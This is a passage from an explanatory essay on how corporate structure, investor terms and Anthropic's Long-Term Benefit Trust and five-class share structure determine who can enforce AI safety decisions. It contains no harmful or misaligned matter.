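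A company could give its reviewer more power by promising not to release a model until the review is complete. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $5 billion, so a company that delayed the review by a week by holding back a document would lose about $385 million. Without such a promise, holding back a document usually leaves the reviewer without enough time to finish.

The same $385 million a week would put heavy pressure on the reviewer to approve the model. She would need protection against dismissal during the review, and the company would need a way to overrule an unreasonable reviewer. It could let the board overrule her only if the board published her objections and its own reasons. The promise would also have to cover the company's own use of the model, which can begin long before release.

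A company may break a voluntary promise if keeping it becomes expensive. A law that went further than SB 53 could require external review, protect reviewers from dismissal and give a regulator the power to act on their findings. Legislators can also demand evidence directly. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation but urged Congress to subpoena the full report. If Cotra is right about standards, a law requiring companies to pass a safety audit might produce little more than paperwork for now. Legislators could still require companies to grant access, keep records and publish findings without waiting for agreement on what counts as safe.

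A small start-up can create some of this power by contract. Its investors could agree to pay half of a $10 million investment immediately and the rest once two outside experts had reviewed the start-up's safety plan and published their findings. The founders would then have the same reason to answer safety questions as financial ones. But investors can usually waive a condition that benefits only them, and they might do so if a competitor were about to launch. To prevent that, the contract would have to give someone else the right to enforce the condition.

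## The company's legal form and the terms investors accept

A company's legal form partly determines whether anyone can enforce its safety promises. It sets what duties directors owe and to whom, and therefore whether they may put the public's safety ahead of stockholders' returns. Founders who incorporate in Delaware can choose between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation (PBC).

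### What an ordinary corporation can do for safety

Directors of an ordinary corporation may spend a great deal on safety if they can connect it to the stockholders' long-term interest. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the fear of lawsuits from profit-minded stockholders is largely overstated. A board that delays a model can cite the lawsuits, lost customers and regulation that a disaster would bring. Founders can also ask investors to promise in advance not to sue. Venture investors seldom sue anyway, because it would damage their reputation in Silicon Valley.

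In the earlier example of a company that could gain $5 billion by releasing a model early, a delay that removed a 0.1% risk of disaster would cost stockholders $4 billion on balance and save society $15 billion. The directors could not honestly call that a gain for stockholders. But nobody knows the risk that precisely, and if the directors put it at 0.6%, the delay would be in the stockholders' interest. Under the business judgment rule, a judge would not try to decide which estimate was right.

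Cautious directors therefore have wide discretion as long as they don't admit to giving up stockholders' money to benefit the public. This is awkward for a company that wants to be candid with both investors and safety experts, because its directors may have to record a reason other than their main one. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that other norms and practices push managers towards profit even where the law allows them to put other goals first.

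### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of a PBC must balance three interests:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the company's charter, such as Anthropic's responsible development of AI.

The statute does not assign weights to these interests. In the example, the directors could delay the model, state openly that this would cost stockholders $4 billion, and still fulfil their duty. They could also release it because customers would benefit sooner. Either decision satisfies the statute if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is very easy to meet, and it protects reckless directors nearly as well as cautious ones.

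Two further provisions favour the directors. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing the three interests, so a director with $1 billion in shares may vote on whether to release a model. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the interests, their failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter makes it so. That matters because a Delaware corporation may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Founders who want a stricter duty can write one into the charter, though some good candidates might then refuse to join the board.

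A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The directors choose the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, so they are assessing their own performance. The charter may require the company to report more often, publish its reports, and obtain certification from an outside body. Founders could adopt all three requirements at little cost, and safety experts could then check the company's published claims.

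### Who may sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue, whichever is less.

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, so shareholders need 24,097 shares to reach the $2 million required to sue. Before the listing, they would have needed 2% of the company, worth $19.3 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Going public therefore made the duty far easier to enforce, at least in theory. Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each could now sue together. They would generally need to have owned their shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so critics couldn't buy shares afterward to sue.

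Members of the public cannot sue under the statute. Someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary claim for the injury, but could not ask a court to decide whether the directors had balanced the three interests. Safety experts can't either, unless they own enough stock or join others who do. Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators make this harder, because they bar the people with the best view of its safety work from owning its shares. An employee with $2 million in stock could sue, but she would be suing her own employer.

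*AI Governance*, published by the venture capital firm Variant, reports that no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first PBC statute. Variant blames vague missions, the minimum shareholding needed to sue, and a remedy limited to ordering the company to change course. Stockholders also probably have little reason to sue, because a suit is expensive, pays no damages, and may lower the value of their shares if they win. It is possible, though less likely, that there are no successful cases because directors have balanced the interests well. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also expect little from the PBC form, since a company can use the public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit.

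There is also little experience with publicly traded PBCs. According to Ortutay, few exist, and those that do, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic.

Variant recommends putting the mission and any veto in the company's charter, because the board cannot rewrite the charter on its own. It also recommends language specific enough for a court to check against the facts. A judge would struggle to decide whether a company had developed AI "responsibly", but could much more easily decide whether it had released a model before an outside reviewer published her findings.

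### When someone offers to buy the company

Ordinary corporations and public benefit corporations differ most clearly when a buyer offers cash for the whole company. Directors of an ordinary corporation can no longer appeal to the stockholders' long-term interest, because the stockholders will not own shares after the sale. Delaware courts then expect the board to seek the best price, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Because of this rule, Twitter's directors had little choice about Elon Musk's offer in 2022. Gadinis told Ortutay that a public benefit charter is an attempt to avoid that situation.

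If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors would have had to consider the sale's effect on public debate as well as the price. They might still have sold, because the statute would have allowed them to refuse the offer but not required it. Stockholders elect a PBC's directors, as in an ordinary corporation, so those who wanted the money could have elected a new board.

Suppose a frontier developer offers twice what a small safety-tools company is worth because it wants the company's engineers to make its own models more capable. If the company is a public benefit corporation, its directors could turn the offer down for that reason. Directors of an ordinary corporation would find this much harder once they had decided to sell.

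Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because of its public benefit status. If any did, demand from other investors more than made up for it. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. A day later, the company raised this to 980 million shares at $83. Anthropic (2026) ultimately sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

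An ordinary corporation with the same business might have raised even more, but there is no way to check. An unusual legal form is probably a bigger risk for less famous companies. Weiss warns that it can cause friction with venture investors, who have limited time and many other start-ups to consider.

### Vetoes and information rights

Investors rely more on powers they negotiate before investing than on suing directors. They ask for vetoes and information partly because founders usually know much more about what the technology can do. They also gain board seats as the company grows. Ewens and Malenko's study of start-up boards found that founders control the typical board at first. After the second round of financing, founders and investors share control, and an independent director holds the deciding vote. Later, the venture investors take control. So a founder who promises to put safety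 first may no longer control the board by the time the company has a dangerous model.

Founders can negotiate a list of decisions that investors may not veto, such as delaying a release or publishing the results of a failed safety test. They should be especially careful with any veto over the annual budget, because an investor could use it to close the safety team without objecting to safety.

A veto can also protect safety. Weiss notes that an ordinary corporation's charter or stockholder agreement can give veto rights to stockholders who care about its social mission. A charitable fund might invest $500,000 and receive the right to veto any weakening of the safety policy. The fund could also have the right to enforce a safety condition on later payments, so that commercial investors could not waive the condition alone.

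Founders may have to accept a lower valuation if investors give up the usual vetoes. Suppose an investor would pay $10 million for 20% of a start-up with the vetoes, which values the company at $50 million. Without them, she thinks it is worth only $40 million, so the founders must either give her 25% for the same money or accept $8 million for 20%. The figures are illustrative, and a founder whom every investor wants to back may not have to accept any discount.

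*When Everyone Wants In* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that founders of the most sought-after AI start-ups are negotiating for control over the chief executive's job, the make-up of the board and the overall vote, and are winning such concessions more often and in earlier rounds. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly obtained a board structure that gave her unusually strong voting power at her new start-up. But Nnamdi Okike, a venture investor, told Fortune (2025) that this was rare and that most investors would not agree to it. According to the same article, later investors will probably demand ordinary terms if a company performs poorly. Founder control also protects safety only as long as the founder wants it to.

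A company gives up less by granting information rights, and refusing them would look suspicious, but these rights still give investors influence. According to Weiss, investors use what they learn to decide whether to invest again. If they see that a company will run out of money during a safety delay, they can make new funding conditional on ending the delay. To be able to wait six months, a start-up that spends $1 million a month must keep $6 million in reserve. If it has just raised $10 million, it can spend only $4 million before it needs to raise more.

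### Limits on investors' returns

A company can also limit how much investors may gain. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it created a for-profit business under its nonprofit parent. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If her share of the profits and sale proceeds came to $3 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If her $10 million had bought 1% of the business and later share sales had not diluted her stake, the business would have to be worth more than $100 billion for the cap to cost her anything. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes a critic who called the cap "so high that it might as well not exist".

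Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps. Weiss repeats a rumour that Microsoft's returns on its $1 billion investment in 2019 were capped at 20 times that amount, or $20 billion.

A cap on returns low enough to change investors' behaviour would probably also drive many of them away. The venture fund in the earlier example put $10 million into each of ten companies and needed its two successes to return 13 times their cost. Its plan would still work with a cap of 100 times, which would let the two return up to $2 billion. A cap of 10 times would limit them to $200 million. With the $40 million from the four companies that broke even, the fund would get $240 million and miss its $300 million target.

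Weiss doubts that caps make investors more careful. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to technology or to win a customer for their computing services, and a cap on profits does not limit those benefits. Caps may also discourage precautions that pay off slowly. An investor who has nearly reached her cap has little to gain if safety research makes the company worth $50 billion more in ten years, but she could lose money if the cost of that research lowers the company's value now.

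That is a good objection to relying on caps to fund long-term research, but it is less persuasive for decisions about when to release a model. If all the investors in the earlier example had reached their caps, they would get none of the $5 billion from an early release, while a disaster would still wipe out their stakes. They would therefore favour a delay if releasing early carried any risk of disaster. A cap can make investors more cautious, but mainly once the company is enormously successful.

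OpenAI's experience suggests that profit caps can make it harder to raise money. OpenAI raised billions of dollars with caps in place, including from Microsoft. But its $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 required the company to restructure and remove a profit cap within two years, according to press reports that Weiss cites. Feldman and colleagues, drawing on the New York Times, add that the investment would otherwise become debt, which OpenAI would have to repay, unlike stock. The caps were gone in their original form by late 2025.

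In a summary of his paper for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss warns that a start-up with caps on employees' shares would struggle to compete for the best staff. Safety researchers might accept less money for a mission they believe in, but the company also needs engineers who may not.

### Votes that pass to an independent board

In an ordinary start-up, investors tend to gain control as the company becomes more valuable. Under "springing" governance, founders and investors would instead run the company while it was small, and an independent board would gain the right to elect most of the directors once the company's valuation passed a set figure.

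The charter could create a special class of shares for the independent board to hold. These shares would carry no votes until the company sold stock at a valuation of, say, $10 billion. After that, they would elect a majority of the directors. Existing structures have some of these features. Cooley GO describes purpose trusts, which serve a stated mission instead of named people. Such a trust often holds a "golden share" that lets it veto a sale of the company or a change to its charter. Anthropic's trust gained the right to elect directors in stages.

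Founders who wanted to keep control could avoid the valuation trigger by pricing a funding round at $9.9 billion, or by raising money through loans that set no valuation. The owners could also amend the charter before the company reached the trigger. A charter should therefore require a yearly independent appraisal, and the consent of the future board's members for any change to these rules. It should also state whether control returns to investors if the valuation later falls.

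Valuation is also only a rough measure of danger, since a $2 billion company might train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon while a $20 billion company sells harmless software. A better trigger for an AI company might be training a model large enough to make it a frontier developer under SB 53. Founders could also use whichever of the two triggers came first.

Most start-ups never reach $10 billion, but a venture fund depends on the few that do. If a loss of control made buyers pay 10% less for the two successes in the earlier example, the fund would lose $26 million, or almost 9% of its total return. An investor would want a lower price at the start to make up for that. She might also press the founders to sell the company shortly before it reached the trigger, possibly to a frontier developer with no such rule.

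### Aligned Structuring

Weiss uses the term "Aligned Structuring" for arrangements that divide control and profits so that the public interest takes priority over profit. The idea is that people make safer decisions if they don't gain from unsafe ones. A company therefore gives some control to outsiders with no financial stake in it, whom Weiss calls "Alignment Stewards". It may also limit investors' returns and choose a legal form that gives directors broader duties.

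Weiss asks whether these structures improve decisions about safety, and whether their benefit to society outweighs the harm from lost innovation. He doubts that the best-known versions pass either test. Founders may put in less effort if outsiders can replace them, and investors may pay less or go elsewhere. Most AI start-ups, unlike companies as famous as OpenAI and Anthropic, can't withstand these disadvantages. Weiss also suggests in his ECGI summary that the structures may be better at advertising a company's commitment to safety than at enforcing it.

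Evidence about results is limited, as Weiss acknowledges. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examined companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. According to Fortune's (2026) report on their paper, there are only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show that the idea cannot work, especially since only two are AI companies.

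Weiss's theoretical objections to outside control are stronger. One is that investors, founders and suppliers keep informal control when someone else gets the votes. Even a steward who cares only about the public may give in to them if the alternative is that the company fails and a less careful competitor replaces it.

#### Suppliers that are also stockholders

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing power and are also large shareholders, though their shares generally carry no votes. The preliminary prospectus projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic then sold more shares than the prospectus had proposed, so the actual percentages are probably slightly lower. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's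 $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12%, which is hard to reconcile with the projection. With either figure for Amazon, the two companies together own roughly a quarter of Anthropic.

Investors also gain influence through commercial contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It also depends on cloud companies' online marketplaces to reach customers, and these brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months, it might miss such a target. The directors would know this before they voted, so Google could influence their decision without making a threat.

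Anthropic has some protection against pressure from its suppliers. It can play one off against another, and either would lose money by withdrawing. It also had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. But it has committed to spend about six times that amount on computing power, which it can pay for only if it keeps growing or raising money. Those bills may discourage a long delay more than any request from a supplier would.

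These figures do not show whether Amazon or Google has ever pressed Anthropic to take a risk. But their position resembles that of Microsoft in 2023, when Microsoft helped bring Altman back even though it had no vote on OpenAI's board.

A company can reduce the pressure to avoid safety delays when it signs the contract. It could ask that the deadline for a revenue target move back by the length of any safety delay, if an outside reviewer confirms the reason. It could also ask for the right to postpone some of its computing purchases during a delay. Suppliers would charge for both terms, since they build data centres years ahead and need someone to pay for them. A start-up could split its purchases between two suppliers, though it would probably lose a bulk discount.

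#### Well-meaning people who make poor decisions

Weiss also objects that good intentions do not make someone a good judge of a model's dangers. People can make unsafe decisions because they have a conflict of interest or because they fail to recognise a problem. Outside stewards have fewer conflicts than founders, but they usually know less about the product.

When the stewards must decide whether a warning sign in a test is serious, they may have only a summary from the executives they are meant to oversee. The people who built the model know how the test works and which results they left out. For example, a steward who had read only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have missed the doubts that METR found in the private version.

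In the running example, stewards could misread a harmless result, costing the company $5 billion and keeping a useful product from the public. They could also trust a reassuring summary and approve a model that the company's own engineers feared. Weiss argues that founders may sometimes make better decisions for the public, despite their financial interests, because they understand the technology.

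Stewards' lack of knowledge is easier to remedy than a lack of money. Stewards could have their own budget, hire evaluators who report only to them, and talk to safety staff without executives present. A small start-up might need only one day a month of an independent expert's time. But even stewards who know exactly how dangerous a model is may be unable to afford a delay if suppliers and investors will not wait.

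## A trust that elects most of the board

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are stewards of the kind Weiss describes. They have no financial stake in the company but can generally elect and remove four of its seven directors. They choose most of the people who can dismiss the chief executive, but they don't manage the company themselves.

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave seven of its founders a combined majority of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The trustees now share control with some of the executives they indirectly oversee.

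### Why benefit-corporation status was not enough

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could already weigh the public interest against profit. In 2023 Anthropic explained that it had added a trust because directors of such corporations still answer only to stockholders and often receive part of their pay in stock. A director who delays a profitable model for the public's sake may lose her seat and some of her wealth, and the public has no way to reward her.

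Anthropic expected this problem to be worse in companies with large effects on outsiders. Unlike customers, outsiders have no contract with the company, so they cannot bargain over the risks.

The trust is Anthropic's attempt to create a stockholder whose interests differ from investors'. It owns special stock that carries votes for directors but no right to profit. The trustees must use their power to make the company balance stockholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This duty is almost the same as the directors' own, and it does not allow the trustees to put safety first whatever it costs investors.

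Anthropic wanted the trustees for rare, extreme cases and did not expect them to interfere in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that executives had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even if doing so let a rival reach the market first.

### Choosing the trustees

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, and the trustees then began electing their own successors. Terms last one year, so a trustee who falls out with the others can lose her seat within a year.

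Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", which roughly means that they should not gain or lose money when the company's stock price changes. In the earlier example, where the company would earn $5 billion by releasing a model three months early, a trustee would get none of the money.

A trustee might still want to please the company for other reasons, such as hoping to work there. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if it had. Anthropic could make trustees wait a year or two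 before joining the company, as it could with outside reviewers.

The trust gained its votes gradually. An earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents and would have elected its first director in 2023. Anthropic replaced it with the trust, which would elect a growing share of the board as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. Anthropic also gave its newer investors a board seat.

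### The board before the share sale

By October 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held each one:

- Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital.
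- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Its fourth seat was empty, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May.

If the board split three to three, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break the tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. So although the trust had the right to elect a majority, its directors could not outvote the others while the seat was empty.

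The trust also had a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as a transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable model. It could not veto these actions, but it could ask its directors to oppose them, or replace directors who refused.

### Five classes of stock

In September, The Information reported that Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve special voting stock for its founders (*Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). Anthropic's prospectus describes the resulting stock structure, which has five classes of common stock.

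| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors, with some exceptions |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the election of three directors |
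| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |

Only holders of Class A and Class N shares have a right to part of Anthropic's profits. When a partner sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A, so the buyer gets votes that the partner did not have.

The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general votes, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. If all Class A stockholders voted together for a different director in one of the three seats, they would lose 50.1% to 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those at Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times.

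The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). They include both Amodeis, who would need two others for a majority. Dina (2026) points out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not among the seven.

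If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the ordinary stockholders' votes, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site TechCrunch. A split among the founders would therefore let the other stockholders decide. Dario Amodei would have some extra influence over the result, because Rijo found that two charities had irrevocably given him the right to vote their shares.

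The founders may choose to give up their control ten years after the share sale, and it starts to end automatically when fewer than three founders or their successors remain. Public stockholders would then have more say over the three seats, but they could not change all of their directors at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving for three years.

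Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Who has that power depends on the decision.

### Replacing the chief executive

Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a model after a worrying safety test, and the trustees conclude that Anthropic needs a new chief executive. Only the board can dismiss him, but the four directors elected by the trust can outvote the other three if they all agree. The founders' 50.1% would not protect him, because stockholders don't vote on who runs the company and the founders cannot remove directors whom the trust elected.

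With one trust seat empty, the result is less certain. If Amodei voted to keep his job and the other two directors outside the trust's group supported him, the vote would be three to three and the motion to remove him would normally fail. If his conflict of interest kept him from voting, he would lose three to two.

The trustees face a harder problem if their own directors support Amodei. They can replace three of the four as they wish. The fourth is a "designated" director. 凤凰网 reports that when the trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. According to KSL, stock exchange rules would normally require all its members to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

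The trust can be sure of choosing three directors, and so can the founders as long as they agree with each other. Employees may decide who fills the last seat, so in a serious dispute the trust's majority could depend on employees of the company it oversees. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's employees helped reverse the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, but they also have a formal vote. In a fight with the trust, they might not support Amodei, since many joined the company for its reputation for safety. But they usually own stock, and a long public fight could reduce its value. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, so those who wanted to vote would have to stay.

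Even if the board replaced Amodei, he might keep some power. The founders could re-elect him as a director. According to Ya Libnan, he could lose his place in the founders' company by quitting, selling too many shares or doing something that counted as "cause" for removal. Ya Libnan does not list dismissal without cause, so he might still have one of the seven votes that control the Class F share.

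### Selling the company

Suppose a buyer offers twice the market price for all of Anthropic. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs the approval of the board and then of a majority of the voting stock. The trust's four directors can block the sale in the board vote. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they may refuse because they think the buyer would be careless with the models.

If the board approves, the founders' 50.1% will decide the second stage as long as four of the seven founders agree. They could block or approve a sale against the wishes of every other stockholder. If they could not agree and 70% of the ordinary votes favoured the sale, 70% of the Class F votes would also count in favour.

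A buyer that bypassed the board by buying every Class A share directly from stockholders would still have only 49.9% of the general votes and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. This protects Anthropic from a buyer who wants its models without its safety rules. It also means ordinary investors can't accept an excellent offer for the whole company unless the founders and the board let them.

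The trust can't vote on a merger because Class T shares don't carry general voting rights. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. To stop a sale, the trust would have to act through the directors it elects. If those directors wanted to accept the offer, the trustees would have to replace enough of them before the board voted, and the rule about the designated director could delay this.

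This account relies on the ordinary rules for mergers and the voting rights stated on the prospectus's cover. A company's charter can require further votes, such as a separate vote by one class of stock.

### Abolishing the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and wanted a way to correct its mistakes. Its outside lawyers described three ways to change the arrangement in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023):

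- The trustees and stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and directors could agree to one, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A sufficiently large majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers called the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority would increase over time, because the company would have more experience with the trust and more need for a lasting commitment. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how large the majority had to be.

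Critics thought the trust might be powerless because stockholders could remove it, and outsiders could not tell how easily. A defender replied that people do not call a president powerless because Congress can impeach her. That is a fair reply if the trust is difficult to remove, but at the time the public could not check whether it was.

凤凰网 now reports that the trust lasts until 85% of common stockholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. But it mentions the vote while explaining what happens after the founders' control ends, so it is unclear whether stockholders could hold one sooner. The prospectus's cover gives no conditions for amending or ending the trust, and the press reports don't establish the exact ones. Those depend on the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with the prospectus.

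Who could block the trust's abolition depends on which shares count towards the 85%. Amazon and Google together own roughly a quarter of Anthropic. If their non-voting shares counted, the two companies could save the trust by withholding their support, even if every other shareholder wanted to abolish it. If only Class A shares counted, holders of slightly more than 15% of that class could save it.

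It also matters whether the 85% refers to all shares or only to votes cast. If it means all shares and a fifth of them don't vote, the trust can't be abolished, because at most 80% can vote in favour. In a company with many small stockholders, a fifth might well not vote. On this reading the trust would be very secure against investors, and its main weakness would be the employees' possible say over its fourth director.

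Before the share sale, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required consent from the trust and from large majorities of several other classes of stock. According to KSL, even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit. But the new holder would presumably care less about how well the directors followed them.

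### Protection from investors

Supporters value the trust because it lets directors make decisions whose benefits may take years to appear, without fear that disappointed investors will replace them. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. As examples of its restraint, it said it had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity work, and had chosen not to build image and video generators, partly to save computing power for research and safety.

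These examples show that Anthropic's managers will sometimes give up business, but not that the trust made them do it. Managers who were already cautious would have made the same choices without a trust, as long as investors could not easily remove them. The founders' voting control now also makes it hard for investors to remove managers.

Investors have good reason to worry about a trust that elects most of the board. Kahn reports that critics expect public stockholders to have little say over the company's direction. If the founders make a series of bad commercial decisions, stockholders can sell their shares but can't vote the founders out.

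Giving investors little power can also be bad for safety. Meta's stockholders spent years raising concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, but they could not win because Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Anthropic's structure would likewise protect its managers from investors who wanted them to be more careful. If the founders became reckless, cautious investors would have to rely on the trust to act.

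The founders have promised to give 80% of their personal Anthropic stock to charitable causes, which weakens their financial reason to take risks, but they would still keep a fifth of very large holdings. They may also believe that Anthropic must stay ahead of its rivals for the world's sake, and giving away money wouldn't change that belief. In its filing, Anthropic defended the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Even if they are, the trust was supposed to provide a check that did not depend on their judgement.

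The trustees could also judge badly. Fortune describes a danger that Fried and Reiter call the "Ben & Jerry's risk": people appointed to guard a company's mission may harm both the mission and the investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on social questions. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors, so a group with poor judgement could keep electing people who shared it. Investors could respond with the supermajority vote, but if it requires 85% of all shares, they could probably use it only after a disaster.

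### The trustees' independence and expertise

Some critics object that Anthropic's board, which included founders, chose the first trustees. A company that picks its own overseers may choose people who already agree with it, and those people may then choose others like themselves. Anthropic answered that it had searched at length for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks. Later trustees are also chosen by the trust rather than the board.

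Of the first five, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, was still a trustee in October 2026, so the founders' direct influence over its membership has faded. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Cuéllar's seat was empty.

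None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety research. The first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems' aims in line with people's. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

In July, Anthropic described Bernanke's appointment as an addition to an independent body that holds the company to its mission. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so he has experience with a rare disaster that markets failed to prevent. Fontaine knows about national security. Stubbs uses AI in his own research and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Daniela Amodei praised his willingness to follow evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field."

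These qualities are useful in people who choose directors. Trustees can notice that a chief executive keeps giving evasive answers about a safety test without being able to design one themselves, but they need to know which questions to ask and whether a reassuring answer makes sense. A trustee with Christiano's background could do this without relying on Anthropic's staff. The trust could use its empty seat to appoint such a person.

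For three years after describing the trust, Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs it, which made all of this harder to judge. Researchers who considered the trust when deciding whether to work there could not check how stockholders might abolish it. On 7 October 2026, loops was still asking for the trust agreement and for a separate voting agreement that the trust had joined, which might have limited the trust's choice of directors. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus less than three weeks later. The filings resolve much of the complaint, but they came after the company had settled the new structure. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the arrangement.

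The agreement also affects who can sue the trustees. As the lawyers described it in 2023, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, the company they oversee and its investors would therefore be best placed to sue them.

### Whether the trust has opposed management

The trust is not known to have opposed Anthropic's management. Kahn's article and the two Reuters reports mention no case in which it removed a director, rejected an executive's plan or publicly criticised the company. This may be because the trustees had little to object to. They also advise Anthropic's leaders privately on major decisions, so they may have changed some without outsiders finding out.

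A trust can influence managers without using its powers if the managers believe it would use them. Outsiders would have better evidence about the trust's influence if the trustees published a short report each year. They could list the major actions Anthropic had notified them of and say whether they had objected to any, without revealing trade secrets.

The empty board seat is one of the few things outsiders can judge. Kreps left in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The trustees may have had trouble finding someone with the required expertise and few conflicts of interest. But during those months the board lacked the majority of trust-elected directors that Anthropic had created the trust to provide.

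## A nonprofit parent and conditions set by attorneys general

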